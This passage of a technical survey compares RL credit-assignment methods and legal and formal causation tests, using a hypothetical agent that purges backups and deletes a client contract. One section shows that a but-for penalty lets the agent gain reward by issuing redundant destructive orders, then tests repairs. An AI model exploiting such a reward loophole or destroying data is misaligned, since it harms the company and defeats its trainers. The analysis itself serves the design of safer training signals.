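| Action | Value before it | Error δ (λ = 0) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
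|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename photographs | −0.1 | 0 | −0.26 | −0.9 |
| Purge backups | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.53 | −0.9 |
| Compress log files | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Delete live copy | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Send summary | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The errors identify the two harmful actions. They add up to −0.9, the difference between the actual return of −1 and the −0.1 expected at the start.

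The last two columns show generalized advantage estimation, which adds later errors with decreasing weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

When λ is 0, only the action's own error counts. When λ is 1, the sum equals the return from that step minus the state's value, so renaming the photographs gets as large a penalty as the purge.

λ = 0 looks best in the table because the values used there are assumed to be accurate. If all the values start at zero, the first loss produces an error only at the last step, and the summary gets the whole penalty. Suppose the agent keeps repeating these five actions and the method corrects half of each error. The value before the summary falls to −0.5 in the first run, and the value before the deletion falls to −0.25 in the second. The value before the renaming stays at zero until the fifth run, when it falls to −0.03. A higher λ depends less on the estimated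 values but brings back the noise of the full return.

Eligibility traces spread an error over earlier states immediately. Each state the agent visits gets a trace of 1, which is multiplied by γλ at every step, and each new error changes all the earlier values in proportion to their traces. With λ = 0.5, an error at the summary changes the value before the deletion half as much as the value before the summary, and the value before the renaming one-sixteenth as much. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) object in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* that such methods measure relevance only by time. They accept time as a reasonable stand-in for cause and effect, but think a learned measure could do better.

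All of these methods estimate averages. The value is the average return from a state, and the advantage compares an action with what the policy does on average. In the version of the example where backups are unusable one time in a hundred, and the agent cannot tell when, the exact advantage of deleting the live copy is the same in the run that loses the contract as in the other ninety-nine. Each run's return is only one more sample for the average. None of the methods determines what a particular run's outcome would have been if the agent had acted differently.

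The averages do have a causal meaning of the general kind. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that observing an action and setting it by intervention give the same predictions when nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome. An agent that chooses using only the recorded state and its own random draws meets this condition, but records of other people's decisions may not. For example, doctors who sense that a patient is severely ill may prescribe aggressive treatment, which then appears to make patients worse even if it helps them.

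### Moving the reward to earlier steps

*RUDDER* (2018) moves the reward from the end of the run to individual actions, whereas the methods above leave it at the end and estimate values to account for the delay. A neural network processes a run step by step and learns to predict its total return. Each action's new reward is the change in the prediction when that action is added to the network's input.

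An accurate network predicts −0.1 at the start of the file-store run. The purge then receives a reward of −0.4, the deletion −0.5 and the other actions 0. Together with the initial −0.1, these add up to the original −1. The rewards equal the temporal-difference errors in the table, but the agent receives them immediately.

Moving rewards within a run does not change the goal, because every policy keeps the same expected return. *RUDDER* calls two decision processes with this property strictly return-equivalent, and they have the same optimal policies. Penalizing only the causes of harm, however, changes the total reward.

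In the ideal redistribution, the expected future reward is zero at every step. After the purge, for example, the agent receives −0.5 for deleting the live copy, which it does half the time, and +0.5 for leaving it alone. The method therefore has no delayed penalty to carry back through the earlier states.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) object in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* that such predictions mix the agent's influence with chance. If a disk happens to fail while the agent is renaming photographs, the predicted return falls at that step and training penalizes the renaming.

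### Looking back from the outcome

Pignatelli and colleagues' general description of credit assignment allows a measure of an action's influence to take later events into account. Harutyunyan and colleagues do this by estimating h(a | s, y), the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it later reached state y. They divide that estimate by π(a | s), the policy's probability of taking a in s.

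The agent purges the backups in 20 per cent of all runs, but in every run that loses the contract. The ratio for the purge is therefore 1 / 0.2 = 5. The agent compresses the log files in 80 per cent of all runs and in 80 per cent of the runs that lose the contract, so the ratio for compression is 1. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is also the factor by which the action raises the probability of the outcome. The purge raises the risk of losing the contract fivefold, from 10 to 50 per cent.

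Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the advantage can be written in terms of these ratios. Leaving aside any immediate reward,

A(s, a) = E[Σ γᵏ (h / π − 1) Rₖ],

where Rₖ is the reward k steps later and the average covers runs that start with any action. For the purge, this gives 5 − 1 = 4, times −1, in the 10 per cent of runs that lose the contract, or −0.4. For leaving the backups alone, the ratio is 0 and the advantage is +0.1. An ordinary estimate of an action's value uses only the runs in which the agent took that action, whereas here every loss helps to estimate both alternatives. This could be particularly useful when harm is rare. But the agent also has to learn h, and it can only learn it from runs in which the harm occurred.

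A second version works back from the return instead of a later state, and gives the action taken a credit of (1 − π / h)Z. A purge followed by a loss gets (1 − 0.2) × −1 = −0.8. Half of all purges lead to a loss, so the average is −0.4, which is correct. However, the proof assumes that every action could have led to every possible return. Leaving the backups alone breaks this assumption because it can never lead to a return of −1. The formula gives it 0 instead of +0.1, so an action that makes the harm impossible gets no credit for doing so. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues) reports that this version is biased in many relevant environments.

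Their main criticism concerns the version that uses later states. The calculation above treated "the contract is gone" as the whole outcome, but the full state of the file store also includes the compressed log files. These files show that the agent compressed them, so h is 1, the ratio is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and compressing the files gets part of the penalty.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, a slightly simplified form of hindsight credit assignment is identical to REINFORCE. In that case h is 1 for the action taken and 0 for every other action. The update for a later reward R is

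Σₐ ∇π(a | s) (h / π − 1) R.

The −1 terms cancel because the changes in the probabilities add up to zero. Only the action taken remains, and it contributes ∇π / π × R, which is ∇log π × R. Every action again gets the same signal. Real environments seldom meet the condition exactly, but images and other detailed states often reveal much of what the agent did before.

Meulemans and colleagues propose a method called COCOA, short for counterfactual contribution analysis, which uses a less detailed description u of the outcome. Its contribution coefficient is

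w(s, a, u) = P(u | s, a) / P(u | s) − 1.

If u records only the reward, the coefficient is 0 for compressing the log files and 4 for the purge. The expected update is correct as long as the coefficients are exact and u contains everything needed to predict the reward.

Describing the outcome in more detail than this adds noise. If a loss with compressed log files counts as a separate outcome, a penalty trains the agent to avoid that particular kind of loss. An equally bad loss with uncompressed files trains it in the opposite direction, and the two effects cancel only over many runs. For a simplified problem with one decision and one final reward, Meulemans and colleagues prove that the variance is lowest when u is the reward alone. When u is the full state, the variance is at least as high, but no higher than with REINFORCE. They still recommend describing the object behind a reward when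 different objects give the same reward, as the lost contract and the fire did earlier.

In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) put information about later events into the baseline. Suppose a power cut destroys unrelated files in half of all runs, with a penalty of 10. The agent cannot foresee the cut, so subtracting the ordinary value leaves a large error in every run. A baseline that accounts for the power cut removes this error.

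The later information must not reveal what the agent did. If the baseline used the loss of the contract as an input, it would already include the −1, and neither the purge nor the deletion would be penalized. Mesnard and colleagues therefore train a summary of the future that helps predict the return but contains no information about the action.

Li and colleagues point out that these methods, though described as "counterfactual", do not compute counterfactuals in the sense of a structural causal model. COCOA, for example, compares how often an outcome follows different actions across runs, rather than changing an action in one run while keeping that run's background noise fixed.

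### Counterfactual Shapley credit

Li and colleagues start from one recorded run and divide its outcome with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing a joint gain among players. A player's Shapley value is the change in the total when that player joins, averaged over every possible order in which the players could join one at a time.

The players here are the run's T actions, and a coalition Z is a set of actions to replace. A reference policy supplies the replacements. For each coalition, a simulator produces a counterfactual run from the same initial state:

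1. At a step in the coalition, draw an action from the reference policy.
2. At any other step, repeat the recorded action if the state matches the recorded state. If not, draw an action from the agent's own policy.
3. If the state and the action both match the record, reuse the recorded reward and next state. If not, draw new ones.

Let Y be the recorded return and Y(Z) the return of the counterfactual run. The coalition's joint contribution is f(Z) = Y − Y(Z), and the credit for action t is

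φₜ = Σ [ |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! ] × [ f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z) ],

where the sum covers every coalition that does not include t, and |Z| is the number of actions in Z.

Suppose the reference policy never purges backups or deletes folders, and the state records only which copies of the contract exist. Replacing the purge, the deletion or both saves the contract, so f is −1 in each case. The purge contributes −1 if it is added before the deletion and 0 if it is added after. The purge and the deletion therefore each get a credit of −0.5, and the other three actions get 0.

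During training, Li and colleagues use the agent's own policy as the reference. The agent purges in 20 per cent of runs and deletes in 50 per cent, so on average f is −0.8 for the purge, −0.5 for the deletion and −0.9 for both. The credits are −0.6 for the purge and −0.3 for the deletion. The temporal-difference errors had the same total, but the deletion's share was larger, at −0.5 against −0.4. With Li and colleagues' method, the purge has the larger share because the agent rarely purges, so replacing that action would probably have saved the contract.

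The credits also depend on what counts as part of the state. Suppose the state includes folder names and the agent renames the photographs in half of all runs. If the replacement action leaves the name unchanged, no later state matches the record, so the method redraws all the later actions and the contract usually survives. If we ignore the log files and the summary, the renaming gets a credit of about −0.19, although it has nothing to do with the contract. Meulemans and colleagues found a similar problem in hindsight credit assignment. The problem here follows from assuming that different states have independent noise, which means that the renaming does affect the later random draws.

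Li and colleagues state two main results about their credits. According to the first, the credits meet four criteria for causal credit:

- An action that did not cause the outcome gets zero credit.
- An action that did cause it gets nonzero credit.
- An action gets more credit if the alternatives that would have changed the outcome are more probable under the reference policy.
- With the same reference policy, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

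The proof of the second criterion has a gap. It shows that a cause makes a difference in at least one coalition, but a positive difference in one coalition could cancel a negative difference in another.

Second, replacing the rewards with these credits preserves the optimal policy. The credits in a run add up to Y minus the return of a run in which every action comes from the reference policy. If the reference policy is fixed, the average return of such a run is constant, so maximizing the total credit is the same as maximizing the return.

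If the reference is the agent's own policy, both returns have the same average, so the expected total credit is zero for every policy and there is nothing to maximize. The trainer therefore has to treat the reference as a frozen copy when computing each update, as the proof implicitly does.

The theorem relies on a stronger lemma, according to which multiplying each action's own credit by its own ∇log π gives the same expected update as REINFORCE. The proof shows this only for the total credit of the run, and the file store is a counterexample to the claim about each action's own share. After a purge, deleting the live copy receives a credit of −0.3 and sparing it receives +0.3, but the true advantages are −0.5 and +0.5. The update for the deletion therefore has the right direction but only 60 per cent of the right size. The rest is in the credit for the purge, which also depends on whether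 the agent later deletes the live copy.

Computing the credits exactly is impractical for long runs, since 100 actions form more than 10³⁰ coalitions. Li and colleagues sample coalitions instead and use each counterfactual run to update the credit of every action. Their method still needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and a company's live file store usually lacks one.

### Causes as changes in the best achievable outcome

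In *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why*, Fatemi and Gowda (2024) look for the causes of an event in recorded data, without a simulator or a causal graph. They define the "grit" of a possible future event B in a given state as the lowest probability of B that any future course of action could achieve, and its "reachability" as the highest.

Both are value functions, so ordinary reinforcement learning can estimate them. If an agent receives −1 when B occurs and nothing otherwise, its maximum expected return is minus the grit. If the reward is +1 instead, the maximum is the reachability.

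A candidate cause A is a change in one or more variables over a short interval. Under Fatemi and Gowda's definition, A is a cause of B if and only if three conditions hold:

1. A ends before B begins, or just as it begins.
2. The expected grit of B rises during A and stays above its earlier level until B occurs.
3. The variables that changed in A helped to raise the grit, and their contribution outweighs any downward effect of the other variables.

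To check the third condition, Fatemi and Gowda prove that the expected change in grit is a sum of contributions from the individual variables. Each contribution is roughly the change in the variable times the slope of the grit with respect to that variable, plus terms for random fluctuations. A cause is sufficient if it raises the grit to 1, because B is then unavoidable. It is necessary if B could not be reached without it.

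One test of the method used a simulated diabetes patient whose blood sugar fell dangerously low after two doses of insulin, with meals in between. Both doses raised the grit of low blood sugar, but the grit fell back to its earlier level after the first dose, so only the second met the definition. Another test, in the video game Pong, examined why a player with a motionless paddle lost a point. The method identified the ball's movement in the last few frames, as fewer and fewer paddle moves could still have reached the ball, and the moment the loss became certain.

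The second condition makes this an account of actual causation, because it depends on what happened later in the same run. But its results can differ sharply from those of the training methods. In the file store, the grit of losing the contract is still 0 after the purge, since the agent could leave the live copy alone. Deleting the live copy raises it to 1, so the deletion is a cause and the purge is not, even if this agent usually deletes the live copy after a purge. If the agent had deleted the live copy first and then purged the backups, only the purge would have been a cause.

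The definition can also count an action that did not cause the outcome. Suppose the agent gives employees irrevocable permission to delete the contract, which raises the lowest achievable risk of losing it from 1 to 6 per cent. A disk failure then destroys the contract before anyone uses the permission. The grit rose when the agent gave the permission and never fell back, so the permission counts as a cause of the loss. Fatemi and Gowda say their approach can handle late preemption because an event with no link to the outcome adds nothing to the grit. But the permission does have a link, since an employee could have used it, and the value function does not record which possible danger destroyed the contract.

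## The same three hard cases under every test

We compare the legal tests, the formal definitions and the training methods by applying them all to the same runs, using three short versions of the file-store example. In each version, losing the contract gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so the return is −1 or 0. At every step the agent chooses between a harmful and a harmless option, each with probability one half, whatever it did before. We calculated the figures from these assumptions, not from experiments.

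### Two orders for midnight

Suppose the only copy of the contract is encrypted and only one key opens it. At step one, the agent can schedule the folder that holds the contract for deletion at midnight. At step two, it can schedule the folder that holds the key for deletion at the same time. Either deletion would make the contract permanently unreadable. In the recorded run, the agent schedules both, so the loss is overdetermined.

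Three of the four equally likely runs lose the contract, so the value at the start is −3/4. The contract order makes the loss certain and lowers the value to −1, so its advantage is −1/4. The key order leaves the value at −1, so its advantage is 0, although it is just as destructive and its advantage would have been −1/4 if the agent had issued it first.

The agent can still learn to avoid the key order from runs in which it has not ordered the deletion of the contract. In those runs, the value before step two is −1/2 and the key order has an advantage of −1/2. An agent that can see its pending orders would therefore learn to avoid the key order only when it has not ordered the contract's deletion, which is enough to maximize the expected return.

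Neither order passes the but-for test, because the other would have destroyed access to the contract anyway. Each order is a cause under NESS. The two orders form one joint cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

That 1/2 is the responsibility of a single action. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) measures an agent's responsibility as its share of the actions that would have to change. Our agent issued both orders, so its responsibility is 2/2, or 1. If two agents had issued one order each, each agent's responsibility would be 1/2.

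Extra variables can change this verdict. In the forest fire example, Halpern finds that the lightning and the match each count as a cause on their own if the model includes variables for whether the lightning alone, the match alone or both together started the fire. Similarly, each of the two orders would count as a cause on its own if the log recorded whether the contract, the key or both had disappeared.

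### Would the agent have acted differently later?

To compute Shapley credit, we need a reference action, and "no order" is the natural choice. We also have to decide what happens at step two if we remove the contract order from step one.

Suppose the key order stays in place. Removing either order alone changes nothing, but removing both saves the contract. Whichever order we remove second accounts for the entire change in outcome, so each gets a credit of −1/2.

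The simulator that Li and colleagues use instead redraws later actions once the state has changed. Pending orders are part of the state here, so without the contract order the agent issues the key order only half the time, and the expected return is −1/2. The calculation becomes:

- Removing the contract order improves the return by 1/2 if we remove it first, and by 1 if we remove it after the key order. The average is 3/4.
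- Removing the key order improves the return by 0 if we remove it first, and by 1/2 if we remove it after the contract order. The average is 1/4.

The credits are now −3/4 and −1/4. With the agent's own policy as the reference, as in Li and colleagues' training, they are −1/4 and 0, the same as the advantages, because the contract order had already determined the outcome.

The choice also affects the but-for test. If the key order stays in place, the contract order clearly fails the test. If the agent chooses again, the contract would have had an even chance of surviving, which is just short of enough for a court that asks whether the company would more probably than not have kept it.

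*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* gives a sharper example of the problem. An assassin can reach a victim's table twice before dinner and follows a policy of poisoning the water unless it already contains poison. The assassin poisons it on the first visit and leaves it alone on the second, and the victim dies. If we hold the second visit fixed, the victim would have lived without the first poisoning. If we let the policy respond, the assassin would have poisoned the water on the second visit and the victim would still have died, so the first poisoning alone fails the but-for test. It passes only in combination with not poisoning the water on the second visit, which is strange to count as part of the cause of death.

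Advantages fail to single out a harmful action when the agent always causes the harm. Suppose the file-store agent always destroys the contract, at step two if it has not already done so at step one. Every state then has a value of −1 and every action the agent takes has an advantage of 0, so no action is penalized even though the policy is as destructive as possible. Training can make progress only if the agent occasionally refrains at step two. Refraining has an advantage close to +1, and once the agent has learned to do it, the action at step one also begins to affect the outcome.

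However, holding later actions fixed can also give the wrong answer. In another story from the same paper, a bodyguard puts an antidote in either the water or the wine, and the assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, so the assassin poisons the wine and the victim dies. If the poison is held fixed in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition therefore counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, even though the assassin would have responded to an antidote in the wine by poisoning the water.

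The paper's own definition, which we will call the information-state definition, starts from a smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause if the agent would still have had the same information when choosing it. Otherwise, it is only a condition under which the cause operates. Under this definition, the first poisoning is the cause of the first death, and only the assassin's action is the cause of the second.

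Of the two orders, the definition picks out only the contract order, assuming that the agent remembers what it has scheduled. When the agent issued the key order, it knew that the contract was already due for deletion. In the changed run it would not have known this, so the key order is a condition. This matches the pattern of the advantages, −1/4 and 0, although the definition uses no averages.

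### A timer and a deletion at noon

In the second version, the contract is not encrypted. At step one, the agent can set a timer that deletes the only copy at midnight. At step two, it can delete the copy at noon. In the recorded run it does both, and the company needs the contract the next morning. The noon deletion preempts the timer, so nothing is left to delete at midnight.

The advantages are again −1/4 for the timer and 0 for the noon deletion, and every Shapley credit is unchanged. These methods use only the return that each combination of actions would produce. In both versions the company keeps the contract only if the agent takes neither action, so no method of this kind can distinguish preemption from overdetermination.

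The causal definitions can, if the model represents how the loss came about. Let T = 1 if the agent sets the timer, D = 1 if it deletes the contract at noon, M = 1 if the midnight job destroys the contract, and L = 1 if the contract is lost:

M = T ∧ ¬D, L = D ∨ M.

In the recorded run, M is 0. If we hold it at 0 and remove the noon deletion, the contract survives, so the noon deletion is a cause under the modified definition. Removing the timer never saves the contract, whatever we hold fixed, so the timer is not part of any cause. The timer's responsibility is 0 and the deletion's is 1. The NESS test gives the same result if "sufficient" means that the process ran to completion.

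The information-state definition gives the opposite result, with the timer as the cause and the noon deletion as a condition. It allows only actions to be held fixed, which rules out M, so it treats the case like the two midnight orders. That result seems wrong as an account of how this contract disappeared.

Li and colleagues promise zero credit for an action that is not a cause, yet the timer gets up to −3/4. Their proof counts an action as a cause if the outcome depends on it under some setting of the other actions. The timer meets this condition because it would have destroyed the contract if the agent had not acted at noon. They describe such dependence as necessary for causation under the major definitions, so a definition could also require more.

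The result also depends on how the harm is described. Suppose the company needed the contract at six that evening. The noon deletion then passes the but-for test, because without it the file would still have existed at six. The advantages also change, to 0 for the timer and −1/2 for the deletion. A trainer could therefore distinguish the two by recording when the loss caused harm.

Describing an outcome in too much detail can make too many things count as causes. Fumerton and Kress consider a bullet and a poison that kill a man at the same moment. The but-for test can count the bullet as a cause if the outcome is that he died *in that way*, because without the bullet he would not have. But if we describe his death in complete detail, a pedestrian whose gravity slightly affected the bullet's path becomes a cause too. It is better to include a detail like when the company needed its contract,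 because the cost depends on it.

### Whether to penalize the timer

Tort law would not hold the timer liable, because liability requires having caused damage. Fumerton and Kress note that it would also not hold a poisoner liable if someone else shoots the victim first. Criminal law can still punish the poisoner for attempted murder.

A trainer has good reason to follow the criminal law here. Setting the timer raised the risk of losing the contract from 1/2 to 1, and deleting the contract at noon did not make that choice any safer. Halpern's degree of blame reflects this if we calculate it from what the agent could expect when it set the timer. There was a 1/2 chance that the agent would not delete the contract at noon, and in that case setting the timer would have had responsibility 1 for the loss. Setting the timer therefore has blame 1/2, even though the timer did no damage in this run.

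Expected returns also penalize setting the timer, but the size of the penalty depends on what else the agent does. If the agent deletes the contract at noon 99 per cent of the time, the value at the start is −0.995 and the timer's advantage is only −0.005. Suppose training then eliminates the noon deletions. It has hardly discouraged the timers, which now destroy contracts by themselves, and their advantage falls to −1/2. Training on expected returns eventually corrects the problem, but more contracts are lost first. A separate penalty for setting the timer would avoid those losses.

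Canceling the timer before midnight removes the risk, so it should also reverse the penalty for setting the timer. Otherwise, the agent has less reason to cancel. Temporal-difference errors do this automatically when the values are accurate, since setting the timer lowers the value and canceling it raises the value again.

### Three missed backups

In the third version, someone else is certain to wipe the disk at midnight. The agent has three chances to copy the contract elsewhere, and any one copy would save it. In the recorded run, the agent misses all three chances.

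The company loses the contract only if the agent misses every chance, so the value at the start is −1/8. It falls to −1/4 after one miss, −1/2 after two and −1 after three. The advantages of the misses are therefore −1/8, −1/4 and −1/2.

Each miss passes the but-for test, since a copy made at any of the three steps would have saved the contract. This holds whether or not later actions stay fixed, because nothing the agent does afterwards can undo the copy. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the information-state definition and NESS also count all three misses as causes, and each miss has responsibility 1. None of them rates the last miss as more serious than the first.

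The advantages grow in size from the first miss to the last because, after an early miss, the agent was still likely to some degree to make a copy later. For an agent that takes each chance with probability 0.9, they are −0.009, −0.09 and −0.9, so almost all of the penalty falls on the last miss. For an agent that takes each chance with probability 0.1, they are −0.081, −0.09 and −0.1, so the penalty is spread almost evenly over the misses.

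Shapley credit depends on the reference action. If the reference is "make a copy", replacing any miss saves the contract, and each miss gets −1/3. If the reference is "do nothing", replacing a miss changes nothing, and each gets 0. "Do nothing" therefore removes all the credit for omissions, although it seemed the obvious neutral choice when the agent was issuing deletion orders. If the reference is the agent's own policy, each miss gets −7/24.

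Training treats inaction like any other choice, so the penalty falls on whatever the agent did instead. If the agent renamed photographs at the third step, that action receives the advantage of −1/2 in a state where the contract has no copy. An agent that recognizes this state poorly might learn to rename fewer photographs.

A court would first ask whether the agent had a duty to make the copy, but the return does not depend on duties. An agent penalized for every lost contract learns to copy contracts whenever copying takes little enough effort, even if another department is responsible for backups or the contract is too confidential to copy. A trainer who wants duties to matter has to decide which losses count against the agent before computing any credit.

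The table gives results for the actions in the order the agent took them. For Shapley credit, the harmless reference is issuing no order, deleting nothing or making a copy. Blame uses the probabilities the agent faced when it acted.

| Test or method | Contract order, key order | Timer, noon deletion | Three missed backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for, one action at a time, later actions fixed | Neither | Neither | Each |
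| NESS | Each | Noon deletion | Each |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | The two jointly | Noon deletion | Each |
| Information-state definition | Contract order | Timer | Each |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Degree of blame | 3/4, 1/2 | 1/2, 1 | 1/4, 1/2, 1 |
| Whole-trajectory penalty | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Advantage | −1/4, 0 | −1/4, 0 | −1/8, −1/4, −1/2 |
| Shapley, harmless reference, later actions fixed | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 |
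| Shapley, harmless reference, later actions redrawn | −3/4, −1/4 | −3/4, −1/4 | −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 |
| Shapley, own policy, later actions redrawn | −1/4, 0 | −1/4, 0 | −7/24, −7/24, −7/24 |

### How a causal fine can reward duplication

So far we have only judged finished runs. If a trainer turns one of these verdicts into a reward, the agent will adapt to it. Suppose each of the two midnight orders earns a reward of 0.3 for the disk space it frees, and the trainer subtracts 1 for every action that passes the but-for test with the other action held fixed.

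One order earns 0.3 and incurs a fine of 1, for a total of −0.7. Two orders earn 0.6 with no fine, because neither passes the test. Issuing no order gives 0. The best policy is therefore to destroy both the contract and its key.

An agent that starts with even odds at each step would tend to learn this policy. Issuing the contract order leads to −0.7 or 0.6, for an average of −0.05. Not issuing it leads to 0 or −0.7, for an average of −0.35. After the contract order, the agent also does better by adding the key order. A more cautious agent might avoid the policy if it initially issues the key order less than 35 per cent of the time, whatever it did at step one, because the contract order then has a lower average than not issuing it. But this is unreliable, since the agent may learn to add the key order before it has given up the contract order.

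The timer works equally well for the agent. If the agent earns 0.3 for setting it and 0.3 for deleting the contract at noon, it again earns 0.6 and avoids the fine by doing both.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* identifies a closely related weakness in the degree of responsibility, which can be lower when the assassin is more determined to kill. The assassin's responsibility for the death is 1 if they would have poisoned the water only on the first visit. It falls to 1/2 if they would have tried again on the second visit, because preventing the death then requires changing two actions.

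The same weakness would leave our loophole open. Suppose the trainer multiplies the fine by the agent's degree of responsibility under the information-state definition. With two orders, the cause is the contract order and the condition is the key order, so the agent's responsibility is 1/2. It is fined 0.5 and ends with 0.1, which is still better than doing nothing. The paper fixes this by excluding the agent's own actions from the count of conditions. Responsibility then returns to 1, and the agent ends with −0.4 if it places both orders.

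### Testing the repairs

The other candidates are to fine joint causes, to fine NESS causes, or to penalize the loss itself:

| What the trainer penalizes | No order | One order | Two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each but-for cause, 1 | 0 | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| Each joint cause, 1 split among its members | 0 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Each NESS cause, 1 | 0 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| The loss of the contract, 1 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

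All three repairs make doing nothing the best policy. For joint causes, this does not depend on the example. If the agent could have avoided a loss, there is a smallest set of actions it could have changed to avoid it, and that set is a joint cause. If each action's penalty is 1 divided by the size of the smallest joint cause it belongs to, the penalties for an avoidable loss always add up to at least 1.

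The fines can add up to much more than the loss. Each of the three missed backups is a cause by itself, so the agent is fined 3 for a loss of 1, and with ten missed chances it would be fined 10. It would then spend up to ten times the contract's value to protect it. NESS has the same problem. The trainer can correct this by scaling the fines for each loss so that they add up to 1.

With the penalties scaled this way, every run in our examples has the same total reward as if the trainer had penalized the loss itself, so the best policy is the same. The causal definition only affects which steps receive the penalty, and so perhaps how quickly the agent learns. For this to hold, each action's update must include the penalties for later actions.

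If each action's fine is the only training signal for that action, mistakes in dividing the fines matter more. Dyrkolbotn's poisoning example shows how large these mistakes can be. Suppose an archive becomes unreadable when 100 of its blocks are damaged. If one action damages 99 blocks and another damages 100, the first is not even part of a cause under the modified definition, because the second was enough by itself. Dyrkolbotn reads NESS as giving the same result. But if one action damages a single block and another damages 99, each is a full cause. The fine for damaging one block is then 1, and the fine for damaging 99 is either 0 or 1, depending on the other action.

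Penalizing the loss itself is the simplest repair, and for a single agent it is hard to better capture what the trainer wants. It works less well when separate agents can each cause the same harm. Suppose one agent controls the contract order and another controls the key order. Each gets 0.3 for issuing its order and is penalized 1 if the contract is lost. If the other agent has issued its order, the contract is lost anyway, so an agent gets −0.7 by issuing its own order and −1 by holding back. When both agents issue orders, neither has a reason to stop on its own, even though both would be better off if neither issued one.

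A but-for fine is even worse, since neither agent would be fined and each would keep its 0.3. A fine of 1 for every NESS cause solves the problem. An agent then gets −0.7 for issuing its order and 0 for holding back, whatever the other agent does. Splitting the fine for a joint cause also works here, because each agent gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 if both issue their orders. With more agents, the split fine becomes too small. If four agents each issue a sufficient order, each is fined 0.25 and keeps 0.05.

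## What a recorded run can reveal about what would have happened

In the three cases just compared, the effect of every action was certain, and only the agent's choices were random. Real systems also involve chance events, such as disk failures and dropped connections. Even someone who knows all the probabilities may then be unable to say whether an action caused a particular harm.

### Three coins that fit the same data

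In the earlier example, an agent stored a file on disk A and lost it in a power surge, though disk B carried the same one-half risk. In one model, a single coin toss determines whether both disks survive or both fail, so the choice of disk never matters. In a second model, the toss determines which of the two disks survives, so whether the file is saved always depends on the choice. In a third, each disk has its own independent coin, so disk B would have saved the file with probability one half.

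The Markov decision process specifies only the two risks, each one half, and all three models are consistent with them. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* therefore calls such processes insufficient for reasoning about actual causation.

How much remains open depends on the odds. Suppose A loses the file in 50 runs out of 100 and B would lose it in 40. Even if all of B's losses fall among A's 50, B would have saved the file in the other ten. The probability that B would have saved a file that A lost is therefore at least 10/50, or 0.2. In general, if the risks are p for A and q for B, this probability lies between 1 − q/p and (1 − q)/p, cut off at 0 and 1. With p = 0.5:

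| Risk on disk B | Lowest possible | Independent coins | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A court that asks what would more probably than not have happened could decide some of these cases without knowing how the coins are related. The choice of A passes the but-for test under every model if B's risk is 0.1 and fails under every model if B's risk is 0.8. At 0.4, the verdict depends on the model. The lowest possible probability that B would have avoided the harm exceeds one half only when A's risk is more than twice B's.

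### Writing chance as background noise

Any decision process can take the form of a structural causal model, as Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, explain. Each random step becomes a fixed function of the state, the action and a separate noise variable:

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, Uₜ).

The agent's own random choices get noise variables too, and the steps of abduction, action and prediction then give the counterfactual.

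Buesing and colleagues tested this on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Moves had deterministic effects, but the starting layout was random and the agent saw each tile correctly only about a tenth of the time. A trained network could reliably reconstruct the layout from a full run of 50 steps. Simulating other policies on the reconstructed layouts then gave accurate estimates of how well those policies would do. Buesing and colleagues warn that poor inference could lead to blaming the agent for something the environment caused.

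They had given their model the true rules of the game, so only the noise was unknown. With the disks, the function f is unknown too. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show how much this matters with an action that has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
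| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

One way to build f is to lay the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability. A random point U on the line then picks the outcome. Suppose outcome 2 occurred, so U lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative, the same U would certainly have produced outcome 3 if the outcomes lie in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, or outcome 4 if outcomes 3 and 4 swap places. Both orders match every probability in the table, so no data can distinguish them.

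### Assumptions that select a model

Oberst and Sontag find a change to outcome 3 unreasonable here, because the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely while leaving outcome 2 as likely as before. They propose a condition called counterfactual stability, under which the outcome may change from i to j only if the alternative multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's. The factors are 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the outcome could only have stayed at 2 or changed to 4.

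The Gumbel-Max model satisfies this condition. For each outcome j, it draws a uniform random number uⱼ between 0 and 1 and computes

gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ).

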